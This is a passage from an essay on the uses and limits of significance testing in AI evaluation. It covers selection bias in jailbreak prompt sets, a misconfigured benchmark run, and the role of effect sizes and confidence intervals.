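Recht calls statistical validity "the most overrated form of experimental validity" and argues that it crowds out questions about effect size, bias, design and applicability. He says that if a trial needs more than a million people to detect an effect, researchers should ask whether they are studying the right question and look for more powerful interventions.

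Some AI evaluations are biased in ways that no significance test can detect. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts came from attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models are therefore expected to score lower. To see how large this effect could be, suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of all possible prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between their failures, and each model always answers a given prompt the same way. If an evaluator tests both on 200 prompts chosen because the old model failed on them, the old model fails on all 200 and the new one on about 55%. The paired p-value is around 10⁻²⁷, even though the two models are equally safe overall.

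Simple mistakes can also matter more than noise. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health benchmark, because the original evaluation had been misconfigured. A p-value calculated from the original scores would not have revealed the error.

Gelman makes a different objection, that a null hypothesis of exactly zero effect is a straw man. In the discussion below *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*, he writes that he cares about differences on a scale that matters in practice. A defender of significance tests replies that good testers care about the same thing, and that p-values, read properly, can indicate which effect sizes the data support. A confidence interval shows those effect sizes directly.

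The best argument for keeping tests is that people see patterns in noise. In the earlier example, where two systems each attempt 200 items once, the standard error of the difference was 4.6 percentage points. If the systems were equally good, one would still beat the other by 3.7 points on average. Without some check on noise, a developer could announce that gap as progress, and a leaderboard would rank one system above the other.

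Recht is right that a significant result should not end the discussion. His concerns are reasons to examine bias and effect size in addition to checking for noise. Effect size matters more as evaluations grow, because smaller differences become significant. With 100,000 independent items and a variance of 0.25 in the difference on each item, a gap of 0.31 percentage points is significant. Developers should therefore specify in advance what difference would change their decision, and compare the whole confidence interval with that value.
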